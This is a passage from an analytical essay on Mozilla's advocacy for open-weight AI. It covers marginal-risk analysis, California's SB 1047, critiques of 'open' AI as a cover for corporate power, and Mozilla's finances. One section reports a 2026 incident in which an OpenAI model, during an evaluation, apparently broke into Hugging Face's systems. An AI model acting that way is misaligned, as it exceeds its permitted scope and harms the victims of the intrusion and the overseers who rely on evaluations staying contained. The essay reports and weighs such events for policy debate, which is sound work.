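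The paper sets out six questions that a study of misuse should answer, and applies them to two cases.

| Question | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the threat? | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
| What risk exists already? | Attackers have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools |
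| What defences exist already? | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images |
| What do open models add? | No known successful use by attackers | Easy images of specific people, with real victims |
| How hard is it to defend against? | Defenders can use AI too | Very hard, since the models run on a laptop |
| What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to good tools | Released models will stay in use |
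| **Marginal risk in 2024** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six did not fully answer the questions. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models make things worse.

Their clearest example of harm is sexual images made without consent. This example is awkward for Mozilla because open models have worsened a present harm close to the subject of Neema Iyer's fellowship on online violence against women. Casper and colleagues add that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

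The low rating for software flaws applied to early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. AI has become much better at hacking since then, so someone would have to repeat the analysis before relying on it today.

The choice of baseline can also change the answer. Suppose that 10 out of 100 would-be attackers succeed with a search engine, 14 with a closed model and 15 with an open one. The open model adds five successes over the search engine but only one over the closed model. If the next closed model raises the figure to 20 and the next open one to 21, a regulator who compared open models only with closed ones would see no change in marginal risk, even though attacks would succeed about twice as often as with a search engine.

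Kapoor and colleagues' marginal risk framework covers deliberate misuse of known kinds. They left out AI takeover and dangers nobody has thought of yet, so the framework can't be used to answer someone whose main fear is loss of control. They also didn't offer a way to weigh the risks of release against its benefits.

Mozilla adopted the concept of marginal risk almost immediately. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised a letter to Gina Raimondo about open models, separate from that month's letter to her about the AI Safety Institute. According to Mozilla (2024), the nearly 50 signatories asked the Commerce Department to judge open models by their marginal risk and pointed to "limited evidence" that such models create new risks. Kapoor and colleagues had found too little evidence to determine the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. That can justify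 waiting before restricting open models, but it doesn't show that they are safe.

The evidence is still thin. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. A useful test would give the same harmful task to three similar groups, one using an open model with its safeguards removed, one using a closed model and one using only the web. It would also need to estimate how much releasing the open model helps defenders.

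### SB 1047

The dispute reached California's legislature in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, aimed to prevent "critical harms" from the largest AI models. It would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause or enable such harm, and to identify tests that could support that assurance. The duty also covered derivatives, including versions modified by other people. From 2027, a new state body would have had wide discretion to decide which models the law covered.

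Mozilla (2024) objected to the bill in an August letter with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. They found the term "reasonable assurance" too vague, thought the bill defined open source too narrowly, and feared that its limits on computing power would soon apply to startups and universities. But they supported its plan for CalCompute, a public source of computing power for researchers.

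They mainly objected that developers can't certify what strangers will do with a general-purpose tool. The maker of a word processor, they wrote in the letter, can't guarantee that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. The comparison is weak because a word processor gives a kidnapper almost no new ability, while an AI model might supply expertise that an attacker lacks. Still, they were right that the duty to certify would fall hardest on open developers, who can't monitor their users or control modified copies.

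The safety side also relies on the fact that developers lose control of a model once they release it. Seger and colleagues treat this as a reason not to release a sufficiently dangerous model, while Mozilla treated it as a reason not to hold the developer responsible for everything that followed. The legislature passed the bill on 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

### Mozilla's "different AI safety"

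Mozilla also tried to work out what openness should mean in practice. In early 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 experts for the first Columbia Convening. Its proceedings, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), include a summary of the work on marginal risk. A second meeting of more than 45 experts that November produced "A Research Agenda for a Different AI Safety". Raji helped prepare it, and Birhane, Surman and Sayash Kapoor took part.

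Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) describes five lines of work: gaps in definitions of harm, safety tools for open models, classifiers that detect harmful content, the risks of AI agents, and public participation. Much of this would help well-meaning developers who can't find good safety tools. It would do less against malicious ones, since anyone running a model on their own computer can switch off a classifier.

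The work on agents came closer to the safety side's concerns than anything in the fellowships, because it dealt with a small version of loss of control. Participants considered agents that choose a babysitter or book a holiday, and noted that a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to harm. They also discussed agents whose objectives differ from their users', and when a human should have to step in.

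The first convening eventually led to a paper in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, co-written by Surman. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026) explains that the paper treats openness as a matter of degree. A developer can publish a model's weights but keep its training data private, or share its code but say little about how it was tested. The paper does not recommend one level of openness for every system. Treating openness this way is a considerable improvement on calling it an "antidote", because it lets people ask which component to open, to whom, and what that would achieve.

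The paper also argues that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including its filters, moderation and governance. That is true of a product that a company runs for its customers, but anyone who downloads the weights chooses the surrounding system and may choose to have no safeguards.

### The Hugging Face breach and the 2026 letter

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events and took hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left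 the company.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that open models were the fastest way to give every defender the capabilities attackers already had (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A day later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the breach during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

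Mozilla then joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies and foundations that NVIDIA launched on 27 July to build open security tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* presents the breach as proof that defenders need advanced open models.

The breach is good evidence for the modest conclusion of Mozilla's 2023 statement, because a closed developer lost control of its models and an open-weight model helped the victim respond. The breach is much weaker evidence for the slogan, because an attacker can download GLM-5.2 as easily as a defender can, and one incident doesn't show which of them gains more. Closed companies could also solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams less restricted access, though a victim would have to arrange that before an attack. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument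 against safety measures on hosted models".

Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, made the more practical argument in Artifacts' *Open it up* that a ban on open models would not stop bad actors but would leave much of the internet with no experience of the technology until a breach happened. This is persuasive for models that are already public, but less so for unreleased models, since keeping them closed would deny them to most attackers for a time.

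Mozilla also signed a letter on 24 July urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by early August. In the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the signatories admit that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Mozilla's 2023 statement had made no such admission. The new letter is also more hedged, stating that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to AI safety.

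Google and OpenAI signed, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never sought a ban and considered open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to establish whether open ones are riskier. Anthropic, which sells closed models, has an interest in the answer, as do the chip and cloud companies that signed the letter.

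In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open models, and that he is neutral too. He estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months, which gives society some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. He expects governments to act after the first serious AI-assisted crime, probably before anything much worse happens, but concedes that AI might improve so quickly that the first biological attack is already a large one. A ban passed after an attack would also fail to remove the copies people had already downloaded.

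## Why do some critics of present harms also fault Mozilla?

Some people who put present harms first think that Mozilla trusts openness too much, or that it has grown too close to the AI industry. Few of them criticise Mozilla by name. The most developed argument against its position comes from a paper by three researchers, which was published eleven weeks before the joint statement and mentions Mozilla only in a footnote. The critics who name Mozilla are mostly users who object to AI in Firefox. Neither group appears to have attacked the fellowships.

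### Open weights, closed infrastructure

Widder, Whittaker and West made the argument in *Open (For Business)* (2023) and returned to the subject in *Nature* in 2024. Meredith Whittaker runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and Sarah Myers West works at the AI Now Institute, which studies corporate power in technology.

These critics call an AI system open if outsiders can inspect it, reuse it or build on it, and they accept that a few systems, such as EleutherAI's, offer all three to a high degree. But they object that none of this gives outsiders what they would need to compete with the largest companies: computing power, carefully prepared data, the labour of thousands of data workers, and a way to reach customers.

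One of their main examples is Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 and called open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, disagreed.

| What a competitor needs | What Meta's release provided | What large firms kept |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model | Free weights, with commercial use allowed | Control of the licence, which Meta wrote itself |
| Training data | Almost no information | The choices about data that shape every adapted version |
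| Power to train a new model | Nothing | Specialised chips and the money to buy them |
| Power to serve many users | Nothing | Cloud computing, which a handful of companies rent out |
| Development tools | PyTorch, which is free and open | Influence over PyTorch, since three of its four lead contributors worked for Meta |

A start-up that adapts Llama 2 to give legal advice saves the cost of training a model, but it can't check what Meta trained the model on. If the product becomes popular, the start-up will probably have to rent servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If it publishes its improvements, Meta can use them, because they fit Meta's own design. A Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor" from an earlier Llama model.

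The word "open" also helps large companies in politics. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub and a trade group representing IBM and Oracle all warned that the rules would hurt open-source development. Widder and colleagues found it suspicious that the firms supposedly threatened by open AI were lobbying so hard for it. The computer scientist Zeerak Talat, whom they cite, pointed out that an exemption could hurt small companies. If the law exempted Llama 2, the start-up with the legal chatbot would have to prove that its product was safe, although Meta had made most of the decisions that determine whether it is.

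The paper makes a stronger case about who controls the resources needed to build AI than about how much open models change the market, which it doesn't measure. Parts of it are also out of date. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* (2026), a strategy by its technology chief, points to small models that organisations can run on hardware they already own, so the start-up might no longer need a cloud company. DeepSeek R1 and GLM-5.2 also came from outside the American firms the paper mostly discusses. But the same strategy calls computing power "the choke point", and training a leading model from scratch is still far beyond most organisations.

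### A divided side

In *A Third Way on AI*, published a week after the joint statement, Mozilla linked to the paper and warned that open source could "be twisted to further consolidate power if it's not done right". Widder and colleagues make a stronger claim, that even open source done right does not change who holds the computing power.

The post also quoted Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's warning that licensing large models would increase concentration. Widder and colleagues had already replied to them in August that the concentration exists without any licences. They added that an industry relying on a few open models has the same single points of failure as one relying on a few closed models.

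Their paper also bears on the statement's claim that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They agree that access makes audits possible, but point out that somebody has to pay for them. Their example is OpenSSL, open-source software that protected about two-thirds of websites while receiving $2,000 a year in donations. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could expose passwords. Anyone could have read the code, but too few people had the time and money to check it. This counts against the statement's slogan, but it is a good argument for the fellowships, since Mozilla was paying Deborah Raji and others to carry out audits and build auditing tools.

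Some people who shared these worries still signed the statement, including Amba Kak of AI Now, West's institute, and Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI. Widder and colleagues had thanked all three for comments on their paper. The two positions are compatible if the statement means only that openness helps with scrutiny. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, also signed. In *AI and the Commons* (January 2024), Open Future agreed with Widder and colleagues that openness alone was not "a magic bullet". It called for investment in public digital infrastructure, which would address the shortage of computing power more directly than another open model would.

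### The company Mozilla kept

Widder and colleagues advise readers to judge arguments for open AI by considering the interests of the people making them. This advice is awkward for Mozilla when applied to the joint statement. Besides the people from Meta and Mistral, Mozilla's co-signatories included Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Meta makes most of its money from targeted advertising, which was the subject of Lucy Purdon's fellowship. Meta also runs social media platforms, and Lori Regattieri and Neema Iyer were studying harms on such platforms.

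Mozilla replies in the statement, where the signatories describe their perspectives as "different, and sometimes divergent". In *A Third Way on AI*, Mozilla presented this mix of views as a strength and welcomed people who would work "even alongside people they usually disagree with".

This is a reasonable defence against the charge of hypocrisy. Coalitions often include rivals, and an argument doesn't become false because Meta likes it. The better objection is that signing didn't require Meta to change anything. The signatories called for "openness, transparency, and broad access", yet Meta had kept Llama 2's training data secret and could sign without disclosing it. If Mozilla had asked companies to disclose their data or accept outside audits, their signatures would have meant more, though it would presumably have collected fewer of them.

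A week later Mozilla took a tougher position, asking for regulation that holds companies accountable and for stricter enforcement of competition law. It also criticised Google, Amazon and Microsoft for buying stakes in AI laboratories. It didn't name Meta, although its complaint about social media platforms that acquire their competitors fits Meta well. In 2026 Mozilla again joined large companies by signing the letter Microsoft had organised on open-weight models.

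### Mozilla's own stake in AI

Mozilla has a commercial interest in open AI too. In 2023 it founded Mozilla.ai, a company that makes open-source AI tools, with $30 million. Mozilla Ventures, which started with $35 million, invests in technology start-ups, including open-source AI companies. Its head, Mohamed Nanabhay, signed the joint statement. In the footnote in *Open (For Business)*, Widder and colleagues cite the announcement of Mozilla.ai as an example of the hope that openness can level the playing field.

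Mozilla's January 2026 strategy made AI central to its plans. Mozilla.ai is building "any-suite", a set of tools meant to make open models as easy to use as closed ones. The Mozilla Data Collective runs a marketplace for licensed training data, and Mozilla is working with governments and businesses that want AI systems they can control and audit. Some of the urgency is financial, because Mozilla earns most of its revenue from search deals, mainly with Google, and chatbots could replace a lot of searching.

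A non-profit owns Mozilla's companies, so their profits don't enrich outside shareholders the way Meta's do. But Mozilla still needs the income, and its arguments for open AI deserve the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

Users have objected mainly to AI in Firefox. When Mozilla announced that Firefox would become an "AI browser", the reaction was so bad that Mozilla promised a switch to turn off all the AI features. Hidde de Vries, a web developer who used to work for Mozilla, wrote on hidde.blog in December 2025 that a switch wasn't what he wanted. He found many of the features sensible. Firefox can translate pages, describe images for blind users and group tabs, and some of these features run on the user's own computer, which protects privacy and saves energy.

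De Vries complained that Mozilla was turning AI on by default. He argued that an off switch protects only the person who uses it, not people whose neighbours are radicalised by biased AI summaries or hospitals that compete with data centres for electricity. He wanted features that stay off until users choose them, honest warnings about risks, and less hype. He also acknowledged that the Foundation had funded work on such harms since long before the AI boom.

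Some of the problems he cited are industry-wide, and he conceded that Mozilla hadn't caused them. His complaint about defaults is harder to dismiss, because Mozilla's 2020 white paper made individual control one of its two principles. Users have more control over a feature they must turn on than over one they have to find and switch off.

### The 2024 cuts

In November 2024 the Mozilla Foundation cut about 30% of its staff. It refused to give Silicon Republic an exact number (*Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*, 2024), but Tech.co's *Mozilla Foundation Makes Lay Offs for Second Time in 2024* (2024) put the workforce at around 120, which would mean about 36 jobs. The executive director, Nabiha Syed, told employees that the foundation was closing two divisions, advocacy and global programmes.

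In an email quoted by DIGIT, Syed described "a relentless onslaught of change" and wrote that focus sometimes requires "saying goodbye to the excellent work that has gotten us this far". The head of communications, Brandon Borrman, then denied that the foundation had dropped advocacy. Engadget (2024) reported that he called advocacy "a central tenet" of the foundation's work and said staff were revisiting their approach. DIGIT noted that he gave no specifics.

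The fellowships had belonged to the global programmes division. Five months before the cuts, the Mozilla Foundation (2024) described the division's head, J. Bob Alotta, as leading its events, research, fellowships and awards. The fellowships continued after the foundation lost the division. The Mozilla Foundation's *Supporting tech's next leaders* lists eleven fellows for 2025, including Kristophina Shilongo, who was also in the 2023 group. According to the foundation's page on the Mozilla wiki, the executive director's office now handles grantmaking.

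The number of fellows has therefore not fallen, but they have less time. Senior fellows in 2022 could stay for up to two years, whereas the Mozilla Foundation asked applicants for 2026 to propose projects they could finish in 12 months. That is enough time to build a tool or audit one system, but it is a short time to follow a case of harm through a regulator or a court.

The end of the advocacy division may have mattered more. A fellow can document that an algorithm discriminates, but the company is more likely to fix it if someone organises users, briefs journalists and lobbies officials. Mozilla has continued to lobby on AI, including through the 2026 letter and the Open Secure AI Alliance, but both efforts promoted open models rather than trying to hold a company accountable for a particular harm.

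### Has building alternatives worked?

Mozilla responds to critics of corporate power by arguing that somebody has to build something better. "Competition is an antidote," it wrote in *A Third Way on AI*. It added in its 2026 strategy that the existence of open alternatives "keeps everyone honest".

Its best evidence is Firefox. According to the strategy, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had 95% of the browser market when Mozilla began, and Firefox helped reduce that to 55% within a few years. Mozilla puts less emphasis on what followed, when Google's Chrome took over most of the market and Firefox's share fell to a few per cent. Chrome is built on an open-source project that Google largely controls, so the browser market also gives Widder and colleagues a good example of a company using open code to become dominant.

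For AI, Surman cites a study by a16z and OpenRouter, which found that open models' share of usage rose from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many models, and its customers are unusually willing to switch, so the figure can't be taken to represent the whole market. It also doesn't show that power has spread very far, because large companies make many of the open models. Surman also mentions an estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist. Widder and colleagues would accept that open source has been valuable, but they doubt AI will follow the same pattern, since a volunteer with a laptop can improve a browser but can't train a leading AI model.

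Mozilla's plans fall furthest short of answering the criticism on computing power. In its strategy, Mozilla calls for shared hardware and national clouds, but its own five commitments for 2026 are developer tools, a data marketplace, work with governments and businesses, investments, and support for the open-source community. None of these directly provides more computing power. Mozilla probably couldn't afford much of it anyway, which is a reason to take Open Future's case for public money seriously.

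More competition wouldn't necessarily reduce present harms. Widder and colleagues blame rivalry between large AI companies for products released before anyone has tested them properly. Open alternatives can also be harmful, as Abeba Birhane found when she audited LAION.

The Data Collective comes closest to meeting the critics' demands. Widder and colleagues quote Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, which fears that giving away its language data would let others digitally "colonise" it. Te Hiku wrote its own licence to keep control. Mozilla's marketplace is meant to give such communities a say in how developers use their data and a share of the money. It will succeed only if developers pay for data when they can often scrape something similar for free.
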